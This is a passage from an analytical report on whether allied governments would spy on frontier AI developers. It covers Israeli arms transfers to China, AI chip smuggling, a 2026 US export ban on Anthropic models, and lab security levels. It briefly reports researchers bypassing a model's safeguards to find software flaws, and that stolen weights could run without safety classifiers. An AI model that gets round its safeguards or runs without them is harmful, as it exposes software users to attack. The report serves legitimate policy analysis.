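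In 2008 the defense publisher Jane's reported a much larger role for Israel, citing Russian engineers who said the Chinese manufacturer had received design help from the Lavi program and had one of its prototypes. Warrior Maven's *This Is One Mean Jet*, which quotes the report, notes that the Russians may have been spreading misinformation. The Chinese fighter also looks like the Lavi, but several European fighters of the period have a similar layout.

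Israel probably gave some help with the J-10. It is much less certain that this help included American technology, since Israeli engineers could have given advice based on their own work. Whether it did determines if Israel broke a promise, though the difference may have mattered little to American pilots who might one day face the aircraft.

The evidence for the Patriot accusation is weaker. The United States gave Israel two Patriot anti-missile batteries during the 1991 Gulf War, on condition that Israel not share the technology. In March 1992 The Washington Times reported that Israel might have given China access to it. Israeli officials called this and similar reports a "smear campaign", according to Reuters' *Israel hits out at allegations that it illegally re-sold U.S. weapons technology*.

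A team of 17 American inspectors went to Israel and found all the missiles intact. On April 2 the State Department announced that the team had found no evidence of an improper transfer. An entry in the Institute for Palestine Studies' chronology of the conflict, *Thursday, April 2, 1992*, notes that the inspectors could not tell whether China had received photographs or other information. Their findings therefore make it very unlikely that Israel sold a whole missile, but do not rule out that it sold some drawings.

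Israel was not entirely cleared in the affair. According to JTA's *State Dept. Clears Israel on Patriots*, Funk's audit report at the same time contained accusations of "unauthorized transfers" of other American items by Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *Israeli Arms Transfers* replied that an interagency review of much the same intelligence had judged almost all the reports of Israeli violations "not credible". Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without seeing the intelligence.

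Later in the decade, a special committee of the House of Representatives revived the wider accusation that Israel had passed China a considerable amount of American military technology, including guidance systems for aircraft and missiles, according to Globes' *Congressional Report on Chinese Spying Indicates Israeli Involvement*.

### Phalcon and Harpy

The United States objected to the next two sales whether or not it could prove that Israel had passed on American technology. In the 1990s Israel agreed to install its Phalcon radar in a Russian-built transport plane for China, at a price of about $250 million. The aircraft could have tracked distant planes and directed Chinese fighters in a war over Taiwan. Israel maintained that the radar was its own technology, but members of Congress threatened to cut American aid to Israel. Prime Minister Ehud Barak canceled the sale in July 2000, and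 Israel later reportedly paid China about $350 million in compensation.

The United States did not oppose every sale of the radar, and it later approved Israel's sale of Phalcon aircraft to India. *Israel China Relations and Phalcon Controversy* links the tougher American attitude toward Israeli arms sales to a new view of China after the Cold War. Earlier complaints had come from interested parties and had little effect.

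The Harpy is an Israeli drone that searches for an enemy radar and dives into it. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s, and in 2004 China sent some of the drones back for work that American officials considered an upgrade. Israel said that the weapon contained no American technology. The United States demanded that Israel keep the drones and suspended some of its cooperation on the F-35 fighter. In 2005 Israel returned the drones without the upgrade and agreed to consult Washington more closely about such sales.

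Israel then created a separate export control agency in its defense ministry. A 2007 law required companies to obtain a license before marketing defense products abroad and before exporting them.

### What American pressure achieved

These reforms are the best argument that technology shared with an ally need not eventually reach a rival. The United States stopped the Phalcon sale and the Harpy upgrade, and Israel changed its export rules. *Between Beijing and Washington*, a study of Israeli technology transfers to China, found that the remaining ties had moved to civilian technology and that transfers were heavily restricted. It also concluded that China's growing economic influence would probably put pressure on Israel to be less cautious.

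However, the United States had unusual power over Israel, which needed American weapons and aid. It also had time to act, because refitting a large aircraft takes years and Washington found out about the Phalcon before delivery. By contrast, the milling machines were already in a Soviet shipyard when CoCom learned of them, and the original Harpy sale had gone through a decade before the dispute. Pressure can stop a delivery or a repair, but foreign engineers keep any knowledge they have already gained.

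### AI chips in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers therefore look for buyers in countries with looser restrictions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions of 14 people over equipment containing chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork gave the destination as Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not require a license at the time. Houston prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse and replaced with labels bearing an invented brand name.

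In another case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent servers to China and deceived inspectors by showing them nonworking dummies. The indictment also cites a recording made in December 2025, the night before an American inspection, that allegedly shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and several other people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number labels. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

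These cases involve companies and individuals, and the published accounts do not suggest that a partner government organized the smuggling. Taiwan's own prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 advanced servers had entered China.

Singapore's police and customs service also began examining several companies in February 2025, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. That June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The American criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Singapore's police found no offense but warned Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*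 (2026).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use the country to evade them (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. The gap does not prove smuggling, because a company can buy chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere, but such purchases make the chips harder to track.

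On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The requirement covers Thailand and Brazil even though both have defense treaties with the United States.

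The rule also covers remote use of chips, such as when a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center in Malaysia to train a model over the internet. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's units, and it works out to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. The rule also applies if the data center takes on such customers later.

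Partner governments now have to decide how far to enforce US restrictions on AI chips. Malaysia's trade minister said his government was investigating alleged re-exports and would tell all 117 approved data center projects about the requirements once Washington explained them, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The threatened penalties depend on distinguishing governments that tolerate smuggling from those that lack inspectors, and the two may look much alike.

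Washington has instead eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about the links to China of G42, a leading Emirati AI company, and feared that G42 could pass on American technology. G42 said it would phase out Chinese equipment. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let G42, other approved companies and the Emirati government receive advanced chips without a license, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

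The department cited the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. These reasons to reward a partner have little to do with whether its chips are safe from diversion. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, considered it unclear what the United States had received in return.

### Why theft makes diversion harder to stop

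When an ally steals a technology, the worst damage may come if a third country then obtains it. In a hypothetical case, the theft costs an American company $100 million in sales, and the United States would have to spend $5 billion to counter the technology if a rival acquired it. The expected cost of a transfer to the rival exceeds the lost sales if the probability of transfer is above 2 percent.

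Theft also removes the safeguards of a licensed sale, in which the buyer promises not to pass the technology on without permission and the seller knows what to ask about and where to send inspectors. An intelligence service that copies a design has made no such promise, and the owner may not know that the copy exists. Inspectors also cannot count copied drawings or AI model weights as they can missiles or servers. The thief may guard the copies badly, which was one worry about the documents Jonathan Pollard gave Israel.

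An ally might also pass on stolen technology deliberately. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* lists selling or trading what Israel learned, especially to China, among the country's reported motives for espionage. But selling a stolen design creates competitors and may expose the theft. A state that depends on American protection also risks more by arming a rival of the United States than by keeping the design for its own factories.

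## What allied governments want from frontier AI, and what they can get openly

Allied governments can lawfully buy, download or learn most of what they need from frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, but they can't be certain their access will last. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using the two newest models of Anthropic, an American developer, and made no exception for allies. The ban lasted 18 days and strengthened the case for building European models. It may also have made espionage more attractive.

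### What a government might want

An intelligence service that copied a model's weights could use the model more privately than a paying customer can. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a foreign service may not want its questions on an American company's servers. Fable 5 also relies partly on separate programs, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and a service that copied only the weights could run the model without them.

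A model's weights lose much of their value once a freely available model can do the same work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, so a stolen American model might outperform the free ones for only about six months.

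Training methods include the choice of data, the design of the training runs and the knowledge of which experiments failed. They probably stay useful longer than any single set of weights, because they also help a country build its next model. But using them takes a lot of computing power. In DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States.

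A government might also want to know what an unreleased model can do and when the developer will release it. If the model is very good at breaking into computers, officials need time to secure hospitals and power grids before the release. This information is worth little afterward, when anyone can test the model.

Some models find security flaws in widely used software. A list of unfixed flaws would help a government protect its own systems or break into someone else's. Each flaw becomes much less useful once the software's maker issues a fix and users install it, which may take days or months. A source who keeps supplying new flaws therefore stays valuable for longer than a single stolen list.

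An assurance of continued access is different because a spy cannot steal it. At best, a spy can warn that a cutoff is coming. A country needs this assurance for as long as it depends on a foreign supplier.

### Lawful ways to get it

| Lawful route | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use of a released model | The weights; certainty of supply |
| Testing before release | Early knowledge of capabilities and safeguards | Whatever the developer keeps from testers |
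| Investment | Financial information, perhaps some influence | Most technical secrets |
| Hiring | Experience of training large models | Confidential files and code |
| Published research | General methods | Details that companies keep to themselves |
| Open-weight models | A copy that no supplier can switch off | Usually the newest capabilities |
| National developers | A supplier under the country's own law | So far, performance equal to the best American models |

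Testing arrangements give allied governments the information closest to what a spy might provide. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped the company look for ways around the model's safeguards. Some British officials therefore knew about the model's strengths and weaknesses before the public did, with the developer's consent.

Hiring also works, because much of what a researcher knows about training a model is not written down. Foreign nationals already work in the American laboratories, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls them crucial to developing new models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) urged Europe to use the June ban to attract engineers from abroad.

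Several companies offer alternatives to the American models. France has Mistral, its best-known AI developer. Domyn, a company in Milan, announced an open model in June that is meant to support all 24 official EU languages. Sakana AI of Tokyo sells a product that switches between publicly available models, and promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The product also uses American models, so that promise is only partly convincing. A ban on one model would do little harm, but the product would have far fewer to choose from if several were banned.

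### What the United States ordered in June 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. In that program, selected companies and agencies use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in their systems.

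On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter required a license to export or re-export the models, or to transfer them within the United States. According to Anthropic's statement of the same day, the order suspended access by "any foreign national", including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

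The cutoff was almost total, but some organizations kept access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic had given to roughly 200 organizations, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. American officials and company executives said that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, The Irish Times reported in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

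Anthropic and the government gave different reasons for the export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns.

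Neither explanation involves anything an ally had done. Allies lost access because the order covered every foreigner, apparently to restrict the models quickly.

### How allies reacted

Anthropic offered the European Commission access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the order ended that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

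Close cooperation did not protect Britain either. Britain asked for an exemption at the G7 summit in Evian, France, that week but did not get one, according to DW. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models.

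Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said of AI suppliers that it was never a good idea to have only one option. President Emmanuel Macron of France said his side would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". But Macron also sought a compromise. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks he led with G7 leaders and technology executives on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

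Not everybody in Europe wanted the models back. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without them because of the cybersecurity risks.

### When access returned, and on what terms

On June 26 the US government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners.

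In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, longer list of commitments, the company also promised American officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for government tests.

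Anthropic made these promises only to the United States, so American officials may learn about a new model's abilities before allied governments do. That gives allies a reason to ask Washington for the information, and perhaps to spy on Washington if it refuses.

The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On July 1 the Commission was still seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos through Project Glasswing, though it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for "trusted partners" to help design such controls rather than have them imposed.

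### Europe's plans for its own AI

Shortly before the June ban, the EU had announced an initiative to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. On November 13, 2026, its leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI. A preparatory note described Europe's reliance on overseas providers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

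Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centers, for about 30 billion euros. She estimated that Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would take at least 500 billion euros (about $551 billion), according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that the larger sum would come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, and would cover needs including computing power and leading European models.

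This is an estimate of what Europe needs, and most of the money is not yet available. An earlier program, InvestAI, had promised to raise 200 billion euros, including 20 billion for the gigafactories. But the gigafactory plan has stalled because member states disagree about spending in the 2028–2034 budget, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) covers a further "blueprint" for catching up with the United States and China, which the Commission received on November 30.

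Even the full amount would not guarantee success. AI Frontiers points out that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026 and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic. At that rate of spending, the money for the gigafactories would last about three months, and the 500 billion euros a little over four years. European governments will probably depend on foreign models for some time, whatever they decide about the budget.

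### Does open access make theft unnecessary?

The June ban did Europe little immediate harm, according to AI Frontiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the publication considered comparable to Fable 5, remained available, and open models were only months behind. Most businesses choose a model that is good enough and cheap, so few needed the best one. If that is right, an allied government would gain little from stealing a model that its companies could replace with another supplier's.

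A stolen model would also be a poor substitute for a commercial one. A government could run it secretly for a few hundred analysts, but could hardly offer it to the country's hospitals and manufacturers without someone asking where it came from. And an ally caught stealing might lose its lawful access. Allies have usually escaped serious punishment for spying on one another, but this penalty would be unusually easy to impose, since cutting off access in June took only a letter.

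The contrary argument is that a country will steal technology it can get openly if it fears losing access to it. Israel's record supports this, because its dependence on American weapons seems to have been one of its reasons for collecting American military technology. A copy of a leading model in a government data center would be insurance against the next cutoff, even if nobody used it before then.

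The argument is strongest for cybersecurity. AI Frontiers played down the short-term harm except in some cyberdefense uses, and noted that the EU got Mythos about two months after the first American organizations. Two months is a long time if attackers are already looking for the same flaws. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told The Irish Times that the ban came just when allies were supposed to be using the model for defense.

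Open access therefore gives allies a good reason not to steal models for ordinary work, but a weaker one where a few months' delay could be dangerous. It is no substitute for knowing what the US government will do next. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply at once, so a source inside the company might have known about the earlier dispute but probably not about the ban in advance. A source in the Commerce Department would have been more useful. Allies have long spied on one another's trade policy, and dependence on American AI gives them another reason.

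### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

The cost of a given level of AI capability falls quickly. Axios reported that in June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run.

An intelligence service that steals a model's weights still has to pay for the computers that run them. Suppose the service takes a year to copy a model and set it up, then uses it for ten million tasks at $1 each, or $10 million in total. If an equally good open model that costs 20 cents a task to run has been released by then, it could do the same work for $2 million. The service would have spent $8 million more, in addition to the cost and risk of the operation.

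The real difference would probably be smaller. The price of GPT-5.5 includes OpenAI's profit, which a thief would not pay, and two models with similar test scores may not be equally good at the task an intelligence service cares about. The service might also accept a higher cost if it distrusted a Chinese model. Still, copying last year's model makes sense only if that model can do something important that no lawful alternative can.

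A stolen model goes out of date, so theft is more worthwhile if it continues. An employee who passed on each new model, or explained how the company trained it, would be useful for longer than any single copy.

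## Whether allied services would target frontier AI developers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly accused a US treaty ally of spying on a frontier AI developer. The closest case involves a citizen of Saudi Arabia, a US security partner, and prosecutors have not charged him with working for the Saudi government. Still, the history of espionage between allies makes some spying on developers likely. Allies would probably try to learn what the companies are planning before they tried to steal model weights, because plans are easier to steal than weights and harder to get lawfully.

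### Reported spying on AI companies

On December 2, 2026, The New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting America's leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. Its reporters used court records and more than 20 interviews with former law enforcement officials, employees and security experts. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), the Times named China, Russia and Persian Gulf states as sources of the threat, along with corporate competitors.

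The NSA made a similar claim on December 8, saying that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not name any country. It was also responding to reports that it was slowing down AI development, which gave it a reason to emphasize the danger.

The evidence is strongest for China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding stole more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for China's benefit.

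The Russian case remains an allegation, and the target was not a frontier AI developer. In November, prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and stalking employees of a Silicon Valley company. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. D'iu allegedly went to coffee shops that the employees used and tried to photograph their computer screens.

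Some reported approaches have no known sponsor. A Google AI engineer told the Times that a woman at a New York gym claimed to come from a town near his childhood home and later suggested lunch near his hotel. Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected attempts at seduction had nearly doubled in a year, though some of the increase may come from staff reporting more of them after being warned.

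The absence of treaty allies from the public record is only weak evidence that they are not spying. American officials have mostly avoided naming allies in public since the 1990s, and the White House official who answered the Times spoke only of protecting technology from "foreign adversaries". The Trump administration has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint unit of the Justice and Commerce Departments that had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Many national security experts told RAND (2024), an American research organization, that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

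### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

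The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications.

Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with Alfozan on WhatsApp and was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail, a proposal that Judge Alex Tse said "seems like a blank check".

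Tse first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, then on November 24 granted him release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyer wrote that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating what he had meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. In early December they asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

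The Saudi links may have innocent explanations. A government that wants AI engineers has an obvious reason to court a citizen who works at OpenAI, and consulates often help citizens in trouble, as the French consulate did for Marc Goldberg in 1990. An offer to pay any amount of bail is more unusual. The alleged job offer is also ambiguous. Saudi Arabia could have learned much of what Alfozan knew just by hiring him, but he might have been worth more if he brought recordings.

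Alfozan is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. A jury could convict him without deciding why he did it, so a conviction would not establish who, if anyone, wanted the recordings. Goldberg's guilty plea left the same question open.

### Which attackers the security plans cover

RAND's 2024 report sorts operations against AI developers into five levels of "operational capacity", or OC. It defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists the measures a company would probably need to stop each kind of attacker.

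| Level | Resources for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
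| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

These levels depend on what an attacker can do, whether or not it is an ally. A capable allied service's standard operations would therefore usually fall under OC4, and a few allies might be capable of OC5 operations. A company that had reached only SL3 would be exposed to both allied and hostile services.

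In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 could not yet be achieved and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

An ally may also have advantages that a ranking by money and staff does not capture. RAND warns that model weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations within their borders. American developers have offices in allied countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. French intelligence could reach Texas Instruments within France because the company had a site near Nice.

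Developers have been tightening their security. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of a Financial Times report. Meta keeps other staff out of its Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees.

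The Financial Times presented these steps as defenses against hostile governments, but physical barriers such as turnstiles also restrict visitors from allied states such as France. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that "state-backed actors" might put pressure on employees, a phrase that includes actors backed by allies.

The filing's other warning, about job applicants with false identities, is less relevant to allies because an ally's agent could apply under a real name with a genuine degree, like the French engineers who filed monthly reports on their American employers. Staff who look mainly for hidden ties to China could easily miss such an agent. Suspecting every foreign employee would also be a mistake, as the Army's treatment of David Tenenbaum showed.

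### Reasons to expect allied spying

Allied intelligence services have repeatedly targeted the leading technology of their time. France targeted computers and satellites, and Israel targeted fighter aircraft and missiles. AI now has both commercial and military value, so a service seeking either kind of advantage has a reason to want it.

In the most dramatic precedent, two spies separately gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb during the Second World War, when the Soviet Union and the United States were allies. The Soviet Union was already a likely rival, so the case is a poor guide to how France or Japan would behave. But it shows that fighting a common enemy may not stop an ally from stealing a technology it considers vital.

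Some of the reasons usually given for Chinese espionage apply to allies too. In Winton and Jarvie's *China's spy network in the Golden State*, Georgetown University analyst William Hannas says that China wants to develop its technology faster and depend less on foreign suppliers. Many European leaders want the same things, though they can pursue them without stealing.

Many allies also have the means. RAND notes that states reuse their hacking tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. Friendly relations provide further access through joint testing, investment and hiring. RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors, which shows that its experts took investment seriously as a route.

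Finally, allies caught spying on each other have rarely faced serious consequences. Judging by earlier cases, a leader could reasonably expect a few weeks of bad press if an operation were exposed.

### Reasons to doubt it

The best-documented French and Israeli operations took place before 1994, and more recent disclosures about allies mostly concern government policy, bids and contracts. This record is better evidence that allies will want to know a developer's plans than that they will steal its technology.

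Allies can also lawfully buy, test or download much of what they need. France could not buy access to Boeing's design expertise in 1989, but it can now pay to use an American AI model and download a Chinese one that is only months behind.

Allies may also have more to lose by spying than they used to, since Washington could cut off their access to American models, as it briefly did in June 2026. But Israel's record suggests that dependence can also encourage theft, so this risk is most likely to deter allies that trust Washington to keep supplying them.

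Stolen weights would probably not be technically hard to use, contrary to the last objection. According to RAND, besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is easier to steal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because it would limit a stolen model to a small group of analysts, making it much less valuable than an AI system the whole country could use.

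### Plans, methods and weights

A spy could learn about a developer's plans from a recorder in a meeting room or from a talkative employee. The useful facts, such as a release date, may fit in one sentence, and an allied government could act on them without anyone noticing.

Training methods are worth more but harder to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's report on weights, consulted 20 experts on how outsiders might obtain such knowledge. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation. Some of the most important ideas in AI are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

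Better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a developer using methods two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power as one using the latest methods. That difference would matter a great deal in Europe, which has little AI infrastructure. Some training techniques also leave no obvious trace in the finished model, so a national AI company could use a stolen one without attracting attention. But only a country with enough chips, data and engineers could benefit from the theft.

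Stolen weights would provide a working model immediately, but they are very large files, which RAND already measured in terabytes in 2024, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. It cannot do the same with knowledge in the heads of hundreds of researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 security for its weights but only level 2 for its methods. An allied service facing those defenses would probably target the methods.

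### A worked estimate

An ally's decision to spy on a developer depends on four conditions:

1. Motive: its government wants the material enough to consider spying.
2. Capability: its intelligence service has a realistic way to get it.
3. No cheaper route: buying, hiring, testing or asking would not provide nearly as much.
4. Willingness: its leaders accept the risk of exposure.

The chance of an attempt is the product of the four conditions' probabilities, provided each is estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. The table applies this to two imaginary countries over five years. Arden is a treaty ally with a strong intelligence service and good access to American models. Belmar is a security partner with a weaker service, less access and more fear of losing it. All the numbers are invented to show how the argument works and don't predict what any real ally will do.

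| Target | Country | Motive | Capability | No cheaper route | Willingness | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Arden | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Weights | Belmar | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.4% |
| Plans | Arden | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.4% |
| Plans | Belmar | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 35.3% |

For Arden and weights, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Belmar is almost 11 times as likely to try, mainly because it has no easier route, which accounts for a factor of five. Its greater willingness accounts for a factor of two and its stronger motive for 1.6, while its weaker capability reduces its chance by a third.

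Lawful access also has the most room to change. If Arden's motive became certain, its chance of trying to steal weights would only double, to 1.2 percent. If Arden lost most of its lawful access, so that the third number rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the chance would rise sixfold, to 3.6 percent.

The real effect of a cutoff would probably be larger, because the conditions affect one another. Arden would want its own copy more, and its leaders would worry less about losing access because they had already lost it. If motive then rose to 0.8 and willingness to 0.4, the chance would reach 11.5 percent, about 19 times the original figure. Reliable access may therefore protect American weights from allies better than threats do.

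Both countries are much more likely to spy on plans than to steal weights, and it would take quite different assumptions about access or capability to reverse that order. Even if Arden's leaders were reckless, with a willingness of 0.8, the chance that they would try to steal weights would be only 2.4 percent.

The United States also has many allies. If ten of them resembled Arden and decided independently, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least one would try to steal weights and about a 79 percent chance that at least one would spy on a developer's plans. An American developer could therefore reasonably trust each ally individually and still expect at least one of them to spy on its plans.

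### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence would be a guilty plea or a conviction tested in court that identified the service behind an operation. The OpenAI case would be an example of espionage by a security partner if it were proved that Alfozan had sent recordings to a Saudi official. If it were proved that he had made them for himself, the best-known case involving a security partner would no longer count. Either way, the case would provide little evidence about treaty allies such as France or Japan.

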